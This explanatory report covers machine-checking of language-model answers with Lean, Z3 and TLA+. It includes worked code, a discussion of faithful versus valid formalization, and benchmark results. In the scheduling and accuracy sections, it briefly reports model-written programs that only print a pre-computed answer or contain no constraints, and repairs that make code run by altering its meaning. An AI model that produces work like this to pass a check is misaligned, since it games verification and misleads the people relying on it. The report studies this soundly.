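# Checking the logic of language model answers with Lean, Z3 and TLA+

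## What does it mean to check a language model's answer by machine?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers questions by producing text. When a question calls for reasoning, the text usually contains an argument that starts from some facts and reaches a conclusion in a few steps. For decades, logicians and software engineers have had programs that check arguments, but someone must first write the argument in a formal language, which has a fixed grammar and an exact meaning for every symbol. In machine checking of a language model's answer, the model restates its answer in a formal language, and a checking program determines whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

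Checking an answer by machine is useful because a well-written argument is easy to mistake for a valid one. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was asked whether a student named Mike has an F1 visa. It was told that international students in the US have either an F1 or a J1 visa, and that a student with an F1 visa who wants to work there must apply for CPT or OPT (two kinds of work authorization). It was also told that Mike is an international student and must apply for CPT if he wants to work. These facts don't settle the question, because students with a J1 visa might also apply for CPT. GPT-4's answer was well written but never mentioned the J1 visa. It restated the two facts about Mike and the rule for students with an F1 visa, then concluded that Mike clearly has an F1 visa "since he fits the criteria".

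Logicians call this mistake the fallacy of the converse, which means inferring "A" from "if A then B" and "B". People make it too. Newer models probably get Mike's visa right, but readers still face the same difficulty with longer arguments, because the prose sounds equally assured whether or not a step holds. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem of evidence, because fluent reasoning can't be executed, whereas a program can accept or reject a formal version of the same reasoning.

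A formalization is a translation of an English claim and its assumptions into a formal language. When a language model does the translating, researchers call this autoformalization. A checker verifies only the formal statement, not whether it means the same thing as the English sentence. Most problems with machine-checked answers come from differences in meaning between the two.

### Three tools and what a pass means in each

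Lean, like Rocq and Isabelle, is a proof assistant, software that checks a written proof step by step. Its home page also describes it as a programming language. The user or a language model writes a statement and a proof of it, and a small part of Lean called the kernel makes the final decision on the proof. According to the Lean reference manual, a blue double check mark beside a theorem in the editor means that the kernel has accepted a proof of that statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports.

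An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists the ones a theorem rests on. The axioms `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` are part of Lean's ordinary logic and are harmless. If the list includes `sorryAx`, the proof is unfinished, and an unfamiliar name is usually an assumption that somebody added. Lean cannot check whether added axioms are consistent with one another, according to the axioms chapter of its manual. A pass in Lean therefore means that the given proof proves the given statement from the listed axioms.

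Z3, a program from Microsoft, is an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver. The user gives it a set of logical and arithmetical constraints rather than a proof, and Z3 looks for an assignment of values that makes them all true at once. If it finds one, it returns `sat`, for "satisfiable", and can print the assignment. Logicians call such an assignment a model, but this report calls it a scenario to avoid confusion with language models. If no scenario exists, Z3 returns `unsat`.

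The same search that solves puzzles can also prove things. Microsoft's *Propositional Logic*, a page of the official Z3 guide, explains that a user can prove a formula holds in every scenario by having Z3 search for one in which it fails and find none. The guide's example is "if p implies q, and q implies r, then p implies r". The user asserts the negation of this formula, and Z3 returns `unsat`, which means that no scenario satisfies the negation and the formula always holds. A successful check in Z3 can therefore mean either that the constraints can hold together or that they cannot, depending on what the user set out to show.

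TLA+ is a language for describing systems rather than single arguments. According to *A High-Level View of TLA+*, it is used for precise, high-level models of what code does and how, and engineers use it mainly for designs in which several processes or computers act at once. A TLA+ description has a formula for the permitted starting states and another for the permitted steps from one state to the next, named `Init` and `Next` by convention. Its model checker, TLC, applies every permitted step to the starting states, then does the same from each new state. In every state, it checks a property the user wrote, for example that no two processes hold the same lock.

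*The Beginner's Guide to TLA+* (2023) describes a toy program in which a variable `i` starts at 0, takes any value from 1 to 1,000, then goes up by one. The program has 2,001 distinct states: one at the start, 1,000 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. In the guide's run, the model checker TLC prints "Model checking completed. No error has been found." The configuration file for that run contains no property, but TLC prints the same message when it has checked a property and found no violation. If the user had asked TLC to confirm that `i` never exceeds 1,000, it would have stopped and printed a path to a violation, with `i` at 0, then 1,000, then 1,001.

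A pass in TLC means that TLC found no violation of the stated properties in the states it explored. Kuppe, in *TLC Model Checker*, describes TLC as a tool that enumerates states explicitly and is best suited to finite systems. Users therefore normally start with a small fixed size, such as three processes, and a pass for three does not prove that the properties hold for four. During a run, TLC displays a queue, which *Model Checking Results Page* defines as the states found whose successors TLC has not yet determined. If someone stops the run before the queue is empty, a clean result covers only part of the system. Even a finished run has a small estimated probability of having missed some states, because TLC identifies states by a short numerical fingerprint and two states can share one. *TLA Proofs* (2016) accordingly uses TLC to look for errors in Peterson's algorithm, a classic method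 for preventing two processes from using a shared resource at the same time, before attempting to prove the algorithm correct.

### From English to a verdict and back

In 2023, three groups worked more or less in parallel on the basic arrangement for language models, in which the model translates a problem into a formal language and a solver works out the answer. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) had the model rewrite each problem in one of four symbolic languages and passed the result to a matching solver, such as Z3. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked the model only for a list of constraints, not for the steps to a solution, and used Z3 to solve them. *LINC* had the model translate into first-order logic, the standard logic of "every", "some", "and", "not" and "if", and used Prover9, an older theorem prover, to return True, False or Uncertain.

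Newer systems give the model more to do. The Sequent-Prover models write complete Z3 programs over several turns, reading the results and revising. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 write both the formal statements and the proofs in Lean. Models of GPT-4's generation had managed this for only 10 to 15% of problems. The steps have hardly changed, though, and each can go wrong in a different way.

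Checking an answer by machine starts with listing its premises and exact conclusion, before anything is translated into a formal language. Everyday answers rarely contain such a list, and they leave out facts that any reader would supply. In an example from Olausson and colleagues, the premises are "when a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge" and "Harry read the book *Walden*". A reader would conclude that Harry gained knowledge, but the theorem prover Prover9 returned Uncertain because no formula stated that Harry is a person.

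The model then translates the problem, choosing names for its properties and relations and writing one or more formulas per sentence. The choice of names can affect what can be proved. In another case from LINC, the model turned "Nazi German politician" into a single property, `NaziGermanPolitician`. Prover9 treats this as one indivisible symbol, so it could no longer derive that the man was German. Ye and colleagues had the model write each English sentence as a comment beside its formula, and found that this made the translations more accurate.

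Running the tool is mechanical, but if the formulas break the grammar of the formal language, the tool returns an error message instead of a verdict. In 2023, Olausson and colleagues found syntax errors in 13% of GPT-4's translations and in 38% of those from StarCoder+, a much smaller open model. The most common error was using one symbol in two incompatible roles, such as `Summer` as a property of a date in one formula and as a thing that Alex loves in another.

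The model can use error messages to revise its output. Pan and colleagues sent the faulty formula back to the model with the solver's error message and a few examples of common mistakes and their fixes, and repeated this until the error went away or the attempts ran out. Kim and colleagues allowed up to three revisions after a failed compilation in Lean. This kind of repair addresses only mistakes the tool can detect, and a formula with correct grammar but the wrong meaning produces no error message.

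*The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a program that runs without error but leaves out part of the problem. A user wants a meeting day for three people. David is free on Monday or Tuesday, Emma on Tuesday or Wednesday, and Alex only on Tuesday or Thursday. The model's first Z3 program listed each person's free days and required a day when all three are free, but it didn't say that they are busy on the other days. Z3 could therefore return Wednesday, since no constraint rules out David being free then. The paper's method includes a correction step that compares the code with the English text and adds the missing constraints. Z3 then returns Tuesday.

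Finally, a person or a program has to translate the solver's result back into English. A fixed rule is enough for yes-or-no questions. For other questions, Pan and colleagues used a language model again, for instance to turn "convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3" into "the convertible is the oldest". The solver does not check this translation or the first one.

### A worked example in Z3

Take an argument with the same flaw as the one about Mike's visa:

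- Every contractor has a badge.
- Ana has a badge.
- Therefore Ana is a contractor.

To test it, assert the premises together with the denial of the conclusion and ask Z3 whether all of this can be true at once. In Z3's Python interface the complete program is short:

```python
from z3 import *

Person     = DeclareSort("Person")
Contractor = Function("Contractor", Person, BoolSort())
HasBadge   = Function("HasBadge", Person, BoolSort())
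Ana, x     = Consts("Ana x", Person)

s = Solver()
s.add(ForAll([x], Implies(Contractor(x), HasBadge(x))))  # every contractor has a badge
s.add(HasBadge(Ana))                                     # Ana has a badge
s.add(Not(Contractor(Ana)))                              # the conclusion, denied
print(s.check())                                         # prints: sat
print(s.model())                                         # prints the scenario
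```

The first block after the import declares persons, two properties that are each true or false of a person (being a contractor and having a badge), a particular person named Ana, and `x`, which stands for any person. The three `s.add` lines are the constraints. Z3 returns `sat`, and the simplest scenario that fits contains one person, Ana, who has a badge and is not a contractor. This is easy to confirm by hand. Ana has a badge, as the second premise requires, and is not a contractor, as the denial requires. The rule about contractors also holds, because no contractor lacks a badge.

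The premises can all be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid. Z3's output also shows the reason, which is that Ana might be an employee. Anyone can understand that, and it is much more useful to the person who asked than the word "invalid" alone.

Now swap the second premise and the conclusion. Every contractor has a badge, Ana is a contractor, therefore Ana has a badge. Only two lines of the program change:

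```python
s.add(Contractor(Ana))       # Ana is a contractor
s.add(Not(HasBadge(Ana)))    # the conclusion, denied
```

This time Z3 returns `unsat`, meaning that no scenario satisfies all three constraints. Under the rule, every contractor has a badge. Ana is a contractor, so she has a badge, which contradicts the last line. The conclusion therefore cannot be false while the premises are true, which is what it means in logic for a conclusion to follow from its premises.

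### Two queries and four outcomes

One query does not fully show how the premises relate to the claim. In the invalid version, `sat` showed that the premises do not imply that Ana is a contractor, but they might still imply that she is not one, which would be a different answer to the user's question. A second query can check this. If P is the premises taken together and c is the claim, the first query checks whether P and not-c can both be true, and the second checks whether P and c can both be true. Each returns `sat` or `unsat`, which gives four combinations. The examples all use the rule that every contractor has a badge.

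| P with not-c | P with c | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `unsat` | `sat` | c follows | Ana is a contractor. Claim: she has a badge. |
| `sat` | `unsat` | c is contradicted | Ana has no badge. Claim: she is a contractor. |
| `sat` | `sat` | c is undetermined | Ana has a badge. Claim: she is a contractor. |
| `unsat` | `unsat` | the premises are inconsistent | Ana is a contractor and has no badge. Any claim at all. |

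In the last row, P fits neither c nor not-c. Since the claim is either true or false in any scenario, P fits no scenario, so the premises contradict each other. Somebody who ran only the first query would see `unsat` and report that the claim follows, which is one of the ways a proof can pass and support nothing. Ganguly and colleagues guard against this by testing the premises alone before assigning one of the other three statuses. This is equivalent to running both queries, since P is consistent exactly when at least one of them returns `sat`. The queries have to run separately, because a program that asserts c and not-c together gets `unsat` whatever the premises are.

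Premises sometimes contradict each other, even in problems written by experts. Kim and colleagues excluded seven problems from FOLIO, a collection of English logic problems for testing language models, because the premises, as given, conflicted. Such tests usually use the labels True, False and Uncertain, none of which describes this outcome.

Ye and colleagues found the same distinctions in questions that ask for a value instead of a yes or no. The equations x + y = 3 and x − y = 1 have one solution, x = 2 and y = 1, so any question about x has one answer. The equations x = y + 1 and y = x + 1 have no solution, which corresponds to inconsistent premises. The conditions x = y + 1 and x > 0 have many solutions, so the value of x is undetermined. Their system can decline to answer in the last two cases, while a program that only executes a calculation has no basis for doing so.

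The test also reveals an oddity in the meeting problem. The corrected program encodes "David is free on Monday or Tuesday" with a logical "or", which requires only that he be free on at least one of the two days. The English surely means that both days suit him. If P is the three people's availability and c is "there is a day that suits all three", both queries return `sat`. A common day is possible, but David might be free only on Monday, and then none exists. The program finds Tuesday because it also requires a common day. Tuesday is the right answer to the English question, and it would have followed from the availability constraints if each "or" had been an "and".

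Sometimes a query returns neither `sat` nor `unsat`. Z3 returns `unknown` when its methods can't settle the query, as can happen when an equation has a variable in an exponent. A timeout means that the search reached its time limit before finishing. Neither result is evidence for or against the claim, and Ganguly and colleagues give both a separate status, "unresolved", which also covers syntax errors and crashes. Better engineering can't eliminate all such cases, because no program can decide every question in first-order logic.

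A definite result from only one of the two queries is still useful. If P with not-c is `unsat` and the other query times out, either the claim follows or the premises are inconsistent, and it would be a mistake to report that the claim follows without ruling out inconsistency. If P with not-c is `sat`, the claim does not follow, regardless of the other query's result.

### The same argument in Lean

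In Lean somebody has to write the proof. For the valid version of the argument, with Ana as a contractor, it takes one line, and most of the text is the statement:

```lean
theorem ana_has_badge
    (Person : Type)
    (Contractor HasBadge : Person → Prop)
    (ana : Person)
    (h1 : ∀ x, Contractor x → HasBadge x)
    (h2 : Contractor ana) :
    HasBadge ana :=
  h1 ana h2
```

The first line names the theorem. The second introduces a kind of thing, `Person`, with no further assumptions about it. The third introduces two properties of persons. In Lean, `Prop` means a statement, so `Contractor` takes a person and returns the statement that this person is a contractor. The fourth line introduces one person, `ana`.

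The next two lines are the premises, labeled `h1` and `h2` ("h" for hypothesis). The symbol `∀` means "for every" and the arrow means "implies", so `h1` means "for every x, if x is a contractor, then x has a badge". The conclusion, `HasBadge ana`, comes after the colon, and `:=` separates the statement from its proof.

The proof is `h1 ana h2`. In Lean, a general rule can be applied much like a function in a program. Applying `h1` to `ana` gives "if Ana is a contractor, then Ana has a badge". Applying that to `h2`, a proof that Ana is a contractor, gives a proof that Ana has a badge. The kernel checks that this expression proves the theorem's statement and accepts it. The command `#print axioms ana_has_badge` then reports that the theorem depends on no axioms, because both premises are in the statement itself. In the procedure that Kim and colleagues describe, the model declares the premises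 as axioms instead. The logic is the same, but a reader has to look in the axiom list to find the premises.

In the invalid version, `h2` is `HasBadge ana` and the conclusion is `Contractor ana`. Lean rejects the same proof because the rule `h1` needs a proof that Ana is a contractor, and `h2` only proves that she has a badge. This rejection is weaker than Z3's `sat` because it shows only that this proof fails, and another might succeed. To establish in Lean that the argument is invalid, one has to state that as a separate theorem and prove it with a counterexample, such as a world with one person who has a badge and is not a contractor. When Kim and colleagues' procedure reports Uncertain, the model has proved neither the claim nor its negation. The premises may leave the claim open, or the model may not have been good enough at writing proofs.

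### Valid proofs and faithful formalizations

A proof is valid if the checker accepts every step, given the formal assumptions. A formalization is faithful if its formal assumptions and conclusion mean the same as the English. Kim and colleagues define both terms in nearly these words and point out that the two properties are independent, which the argument about Ana is enough to show.

Go back to the bad argument, from Ana's badge to her being a contractor, and suppose that the model writes the first premise the wrong way round:

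```lean
    (h1 : ∀ x, HasBadge x → Contractor x)
    (h2 : HasBadge ana) :
    Contractor ana :=
  h1 ana h2
```

Lean accepts this. The proof is valid, and its text, `h1 ana h2`, is the same as before. But the premise now reads "everyone with a badge is a contractor", which nobody claimed. Lean would have caught the fallacy in the proof, but the fallacy is now in the translation, and Lean has nothing to compare the translation with. Kim and colleagues list this as "wrong direction" in their catalogue of translation errors, alongside wrong quantifiers, dropped conditions and premises that the model made up.

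The Z3 program for the original argument is the opposite case. Its formalization is faithful because its formulas match the English premises and the conclusion the speaker drew. No valid proof of that conclusion exists, and Z3's scenario shows why. The check worked as intended by exposing the speaker's bad argument.

Lean cannot find the reversed premise for itself, since the English sentence is not part of its input. The names are no help either. Replace `Contractor` with `Purple` throughout and the proof passes as before, because to the kernel a name is only a label. Lean's developers draw the same line in the manual, where they separate the question whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question what its statement means. The systems of 2023 came with the same condition. Ye and colleagues promise a correct answer "with respect to the parsed specification", and Pan and colleagues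 promise faithful reasoning as long as the formulation of the problem is correct. (They use "faithful" for an answer that really follows from the reasoning in front of it, which is closer to validity in the sense used here.)

A theorem can be valid and its formalization faithful even if its premises are false. The theorem about Ana's badge has both properties, but if the company gives no badges to contractors who work from home, Ana may well be a contractor without one.

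## Are answers more accurate when a solver or prover checks them?

A check sorts a model's answers into those that pass and those that fail, but it doesn't change them. When an answer fails, the system might decline to answer, ask the model to try again, or give the unchecked answer anyway. Published experiments handle failures differently, so the same percentage can mean quite different things from one experiment to another.

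### Coverage and precision

Coverage is the share of questions that the checked system answers. Precision is the share of those answers that are right. Overall accuracy is coverage multiplied by precision, with every declined question counted as wrong.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A solver checks each answer, and 60 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones pass. The system returns only those 66 answers, so coverage is 66%. Of the 66, 60 are right, so precision is about 91%. Accuracy over all 100 questions falls from 70% to 60%.

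Whether that is an improvement depends on how the answers are used. Someone who will act on them may well prefer 66 answers that are mostly right, plus 34 to look at by hand, to 100 answers with 30 unidentified mistakes. On an exam that gives no credit for a blank, the check lowers the score. If the system falls back on the unchecked answer whenever the check fails, accuracy returns to 70%, because the system gives the same 100 answers as without the check. To get above 70%, it needs other answers to choose from, which is why most of the systems below sample several attempts or ask the model to revise.

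A system can raise its precision at the expense of coverage, or its coverage at the expense of precision. If it commits to answers on only the easiest tenth of its questions, it can have excellent precision with 10% coverage. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) reports verification with "near-perfect precision", but how useful that is also depends on the coverage.

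The invented example also assumed that the check stops 24 of the 30 wrong answers. That number may be too high when one model writes both the answer and the formalization, because the same misreading can affect both. If the model reads "at least three" as "exactly three" and makes the same mistake in the formula, its wrong answer can pass the Z3 check. The table keeps the 60 right answers that pass and varies only the number of wrong answers that pass.

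| Wrong answers that pass | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 30 | 66% | 91% |
| 18 of 30 | 78% | 77% |
| 27 of 30 | 87% | 69% |

In the last row, the answers that pass are slightly less accurate than the full unchecked set. The check rejects 10 of the 70 right answers (14%) but only 3 of the 30 wrong ones (10%), so a pass is now weak evidence that the answer is wrong. Coverage rises throughout the table, so a reader who looked only at coverage might conclude that the system was getting better.

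*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how often real mistakes agree in this way. In the study, three reasoning models wrote programs for scheduling problems and puzzles. Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before their final output, and these models often worked out the whole answer there before writing the program, so the researchers could compare that answer with the program's. In 84 cases the reasoning reached a wrong answer and the program then computed its own answer from scratch. Of those programs, 37 (44%) printed the same wrong answer, and 32% were right. If agreement counted as a pass, and the same rate held in the invented example, about 13 of the 30 wrong answers would pass and precision would be about 82%.

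Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 47 computed nothing and only printed the answer from the model's reasoning, so they would agree with any mistake in it. The researchers replaced the problem's values with placeholders and gave the program the real values only when it ran. This removed 97% of the solving done before the program ran, without lowering accuracy. It should also make the program a more independent check, although a model that misunderstands a rule in its reasoning can still repeat the mistake in the program.

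### Choosing among many attempts

Early evidence that checking can raise accuracy came from mathematics. In *Don't Trust: Verify*, Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024) sampled many solutions to each problem, had a model formalize them in Isabelle, and kept the ones that verified. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, this filter beat majority voting by more than 12%. Majority voting returns the most common answer among the sampled solutions, so it fails when a model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts. The filter can still select a correct minority answer if the majority's solutions don't verify.

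*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to logic questions. For each question, the model first drafts a plan in English that lists the people or things involved and the rules about them. It then writes a solver program that follows the plan, with up to two rounds of repair if the program fails to run. The system repeats this 20 times with a new plan each time. It keeps only the programs that leave exactly one possible answer, then takes a vote among those answers.

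The hardest of their four tests was AR-LSAT, a set of questions from the US law school admission test with rules that limit, for example, who can sit where. GPT-4 got 35.1% of these right when it reasoned step by step without a solver. The results for the solver-based systems, which also used GPT-4, are below.

| System | Coverage | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM (2023) | 32.6% | 60.0% | 19.6% |
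| Draft-and-Prune, 1 attempt | 43.3% | 84.1% | 36.4% |
| Draft-and-Prune, 20 attempts | 91.7% | 85.5% | 78.4% |

With a single attempt, Draft-and-Prune is about as accurate overall as GPT-4 without a solver. But it leaves more than half of the questions unanswered, and 84% of the answers it does give are right. Further attempts mostly let it answer more questions, because another program may work when one fails. They hardly change the share of its answers that are right.

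Most of the gain on AR-LSAT depends on discarding programs that don't leave exactly one option. Without that step, accuracy with 20 attempts was 45.1% instead of 78.4%. On the other three tests, where the system was already close to 100%, discarding programs made almost no difference. The step works because exam questions have exactly one right option, so a program that allows two must contain a mistake. Everyday questions may not have a single right answer. If someone asks whether a contract permits a sublet, the contract may not settle it, and a program that leaves both answers open could represent it faithfully. The improvement on AR-LSAT therefore probably won't carry over in full to open questions.

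The filter also misses any mistranslation that leaves only one answer option. Of GPT-4's 51 remaining failures on AR-LSAT, 16 were questions on which every surviving program gave a wrong answer. In another 16, at least one surviving program gave the right answer but lost the vote.

### Revising an answer until it passes

A system can also use a failed check to tell the model what went wrong. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a finished answer into separate claims and sorts them by type. It sends claims about logic, numbers and time to Z3, and claims that rest on common sense or vague words to a panel of language models, because a formula for "is similar to" would need many fragile assumptions. The model translates each Z3 claim into a formula three times, and the system accepts a translation only if Z3 can prove that enough of the three are logically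 equivalent.

When claims conflict with the premises or with one another, the system finds a small set of claims whose removal would restore consistency. Suppose one premise is that Ben is away on Monday, and the answer includes the claims that the meeting is on Monday and that Ben attends it. The system then names one of those two claims in its feedback, and the model rewrites it. Locating the conflict this way seems to improve accuracy. On AR-LSAT, the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 87.8% with a single unchecked answer and 91.7% with the full system, but only 83.0% when the system skipped this step.

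VERGE could accept an answer without Z3 having proved any of it. The system scores each claim 1.0 if Z3 proves it, 0.9 if the panel supports it and 0.7 if the premises merely allow it. An answer passes if its combined score is at least 0.75 and none of its claims contradict each other. An answer supported only by the panel could therefore pass with 0.9.

The gains for GPT-OSS-120B are uneven. All figures are overall accuracy in percent. ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles, BBEH consists of especially hard reasoning tasks, and ProofWriter questions are about what follows from a short list of simple facts and rules.

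| Test | Single answer | Majority vote | VERGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 32.0 | 35.5 | 84.7 |
| ProofWriter | 52.4 | 65.6 | 89.9 |
| BBEH | 38.4 | 41.8 | 58.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 84.0 | 77.8 | 91.0 |
| AR-LSAT | 87.8 | 88.7 | 91.7 |

The very large gain on FOLIO is doubtful because the model's unchecked score was no better than chance, which is about a third with three labels to choose from. The same model got 87.8% on law school logic puzzles, so something about the prompt or the scoring probably lowered the FOLIO baseline. On ProofWriter, a simpler system that writes one solver program per question reached 98.4% with the same model, well above VERGE. With the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, VERGE scored 89.5% on AR-LSAT against 89.1% for voting, a difference within the variation between runs.

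### When the solver makes answers worse

*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a more basic comparison. Five models answered the same questions in two ways, directly in text and by writing a program for Z3. Besides FOLIO and ProofWriter, the tests were ProntoQA, which consists of artificial chains of rules, and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions depend on general knowledge not given in the question. Each cell below shows the percentage accuracy in text, followed by the percentage accuracy with Z3.

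| Model | StrategyQA | ProntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 78.3 / 79.8 | 100 / 99.8 | 88.9 / 94.2 | 94.5 / 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.9 / 67.2 | 100 / 45.0 | 80.6 / 58.0 | 93.3 / 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.8 / 77.6 | 99.4 / 74.4 | 94.2 / 49.4 | 92.5 / 52.0 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 71.9 / 53.6 | 98.2 / 90.0 | 49.0 / 66.6 | 90.1 / 56.3 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite | 67.6 / 45.0 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 40.6 / 75.4 | 90.2 / 73.2 |

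Z3 helped in four of the 20 comparisons, made no difference in one and hurt in 15. The best result was a gain of 34.8 points for Flash 2.0 Lite on ProofWriter, and the worst on FOLIO was a loss of 44.5 points for o3-mini. (The abstract puts that loss down to "factual" tasks, but FOLIO is a test of logic.)

Solvers help most when the question states all its premises and the difficulty is in the deduction, as in ProofWriter. The two Gemini models got fewer than half of the ProofWriter questions right in text, apparently because they made mistakes in the deduction, which Z3 can do for them. Solvers also help with arithmetic, since they don't make calculation errors. If a model already reasons well over the premises, a solver adds little, and the translation can still go wrong. On ProntoQA, for example, DeepSeek-V3 answered every question correctly in text but fewer than half with Z3.

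StrategyQA is difficult for a different reason, because the model has to supply the premises. To answer an invented question of the same kind, such as whether a Roman senator could have eaten a tomato, it needs premises like "tomatoes are native to the Americas" and "Romans had no contact with the Americas". If the model leaves one out, Z3 finds the question undetermined, and if it supplies a false one, Z3 derives a wrong answer from it. Z3 has no facts of its own about tomatoes, so it can check almost nothing when a question is purely factual.

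FOLIO problems include their premises, yet all five models did much worse on them with Z3. Ganguly and colleagues attribute most such losses to failed formalizations that miss correct answers. Ordinary English can leave facts implicit, and a formalization may then omit them. In an example that Olausson and colleagues found in 2023, the formulas left out the fact that Harry was a person. VERGE scored between 84.7% and 89.2% on FOLIO with its three models, while all five models in this table scored above 90% in plain text, without a solver. The models and set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that checking improves answers on FOLIO.

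A model that reasons well in text can be poor at translating problems into formal logic. DeepSeek-R1 had the best text score on ProofWriter (94.2%) but the worst score with Z3 (49.4%). Technique probably explains some of this gap, because GPT-4 got about 98% of ProofWriter questions right with Draft-and-Prune's translations. The three worked examples in Draft-and-Prune's prompt made a large difference. Ni and colleagues found that removing them lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on AR-LSAT from 78.0% to 55.3%. Repairing broken programs is less dependable. In a test with a single attempt, a third round of repair left slightly more programs running but lowered accuracy from 45.7% to 36.5%, perhaps because the model got its code to run by changing the code's meaning.

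Another approach is to predict which formalizations are bad and decline those questions. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* has the model write many Z3 programs for the same question and measures how much their structure varies, on the theory that the programs will vary more when the model is uncertain about the translation. For o3-mini on ProofWriter, the programs for a wrong answer varied more than those for a right one about 93% of the time, though that figure rests on only a handful of errors. For Flash 2.0 Lite on the same test, the measure was barely better than chance. Combining many such measures worked better, and the paper reports that declining the doubtful questions cut error rates by 14% to 100%, depending on the model and task.

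### Scheduling and planning problems

Scheduling ought to suit solvers very well. The rules are explicit, the search is tedious, and the formalization grows only in proportion to the length of the problem, while the number of possible schedules grows much faster. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and grid puzzles, with 100 problems of each kind. Six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, either gave a solution directly or wrote a program to find one, in ordinary Python or for Z3. They could revise a program up to five times after an error message or a result of "no plan". The researchers wrote out every constraint by hand and accepted any solution that met them all.

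Writing a program did worse than answering directly in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and test, according to the abstract, though the counts in the body of the paper add up to 16. Among the four reasoning models, it did worse in 12 of 16 combinations. On trip planning, the hardest test, direct answers were consistently better. Ordinary Python also did better than Z3 in 15 of the 24 combinations, probably because the models were trained on far more Python.

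Using programs also did not reduce the drop in accuracy on big problems. In 10 of the 12 combinations tested, accuracy on the 20% of problems with the most constraints was less than half the accuracy on the 20% with the fewest. A longer problem has more sentences to translate, and one mistake is enough to make the schedule wrong.

Revision fixed most of the crashes and most cases of "no plan", and the remaining errors were programs that ran but printed a wrong plan. In a hand count of errors by Qwen3, one of the open models, 95% came from a wrongly written constraint, such as a meeting window of 9 to 16 instead of 9 to 18. A person could find such a mistake by comparing the program with the text line by line, though this takes time. The study also found some programs that contained a ready-made answer and no constraints, which can't be checked this way.

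### Formalizing the rules once

All these systems translate the premises again for every question, and each translation may introduce errors. A company that answers thousands of questions about one refund policy could avoid most of this by translating the policy once. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from Amazon Web Services, which offers a product of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. A model formalizes the written rules, people review the result once, and the system then tests many answers against the stored rules.

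Suppose an airline has the rule "passengers may change a ticket free of charge up to 24 hours before departure", and its chatbot tells a customer whose flight leaves in ten hours that a change is free. The airline surely means that later changes cost money, but this isn't in the rule, so a literal formalization would leave the chatbot's answer undetermined. A reviewer who notices this can add "and only then" to the formal rule, and every answer that promises a free late change will then fail the check. The same rule is used to check thousands of answers, so one careful review improves the check for all of them, but a gap the reviewer misses will also affect every answer about late changes.

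Each answer still has to be translated into logic, and no one reviews that translation. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, some of whom work at Amazon, examined 950 formalizations that language models had written for 197 problems. For 260 of them, Z3 returned the same verdict as for a reference formalization, although the two were not logically equivalent. This can happen when a translation turns "greater than" into "less than", because both versions may be satisfiable. The paper names Amazon's policy checks among the systems whose guarantee depends on the translation, but the 260 cases come from a research benchmark and are not an error rate for Amazon's product. A mismatch also does not always mean the model made a mistake, because the reference may have left something out.

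Readers can't interpret a company's "accuracy" percentage without knowing which measure it is. If a check approved 30 of 100 answers and one of the 30 was wrong, the vendor could truthfully advertise 97% precision, but staff would still have to read the other 70. To judge any figure Amazon gives for its product, customers need to know the coverage (the share of answers approved) and the kind of policy Amazon tested. A short policy full of dates and amounts is much easier to check than one that depends on the meaning of "reasonable efforts".

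### Do strong reasoning models still gain?

Many of the largest gains came from models that reasoned poorly without help. GPT-4 needed 20 solver attempts per question to reach 78.4% on AR-LSAT. In the VERGE experiments, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from 2025, got 81.7% with one unchecked answer per question.

Ni and colleagues tried their method on newer models with ten solver attempts per question. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 83.0% to 93.8%, while Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.7% without a solver and 95.4% with one. Kimi-K2.5 had almost no room to improve because the test contained errors. Ni and colleagues corrected the official answers to eight of the 230 questions and removed a ninth that didn't match its text, so a flawless system would score only about 96% on the uncorrected test. The result is therefore little evidence of whether solvers can help a model this strong.

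The other difficulty is cost. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and with GPT-4o each Draft-and-Prune attempt used about three times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. Ni and colleagues still found a clear advantage when token use was nearly equal. Five solver attempts used about 31,000 tokens per question and reached 64.0% accuracy, while a vote among 15 ordinary answers used about 30,000 and reached 38.5%. But GPT-4o is not a reasoning model. For DeepSeek-R1, which is one, the reported gain compares ten solver attempts with a single direct answer, and a vote among ten direct answers might have produced some of that gain.

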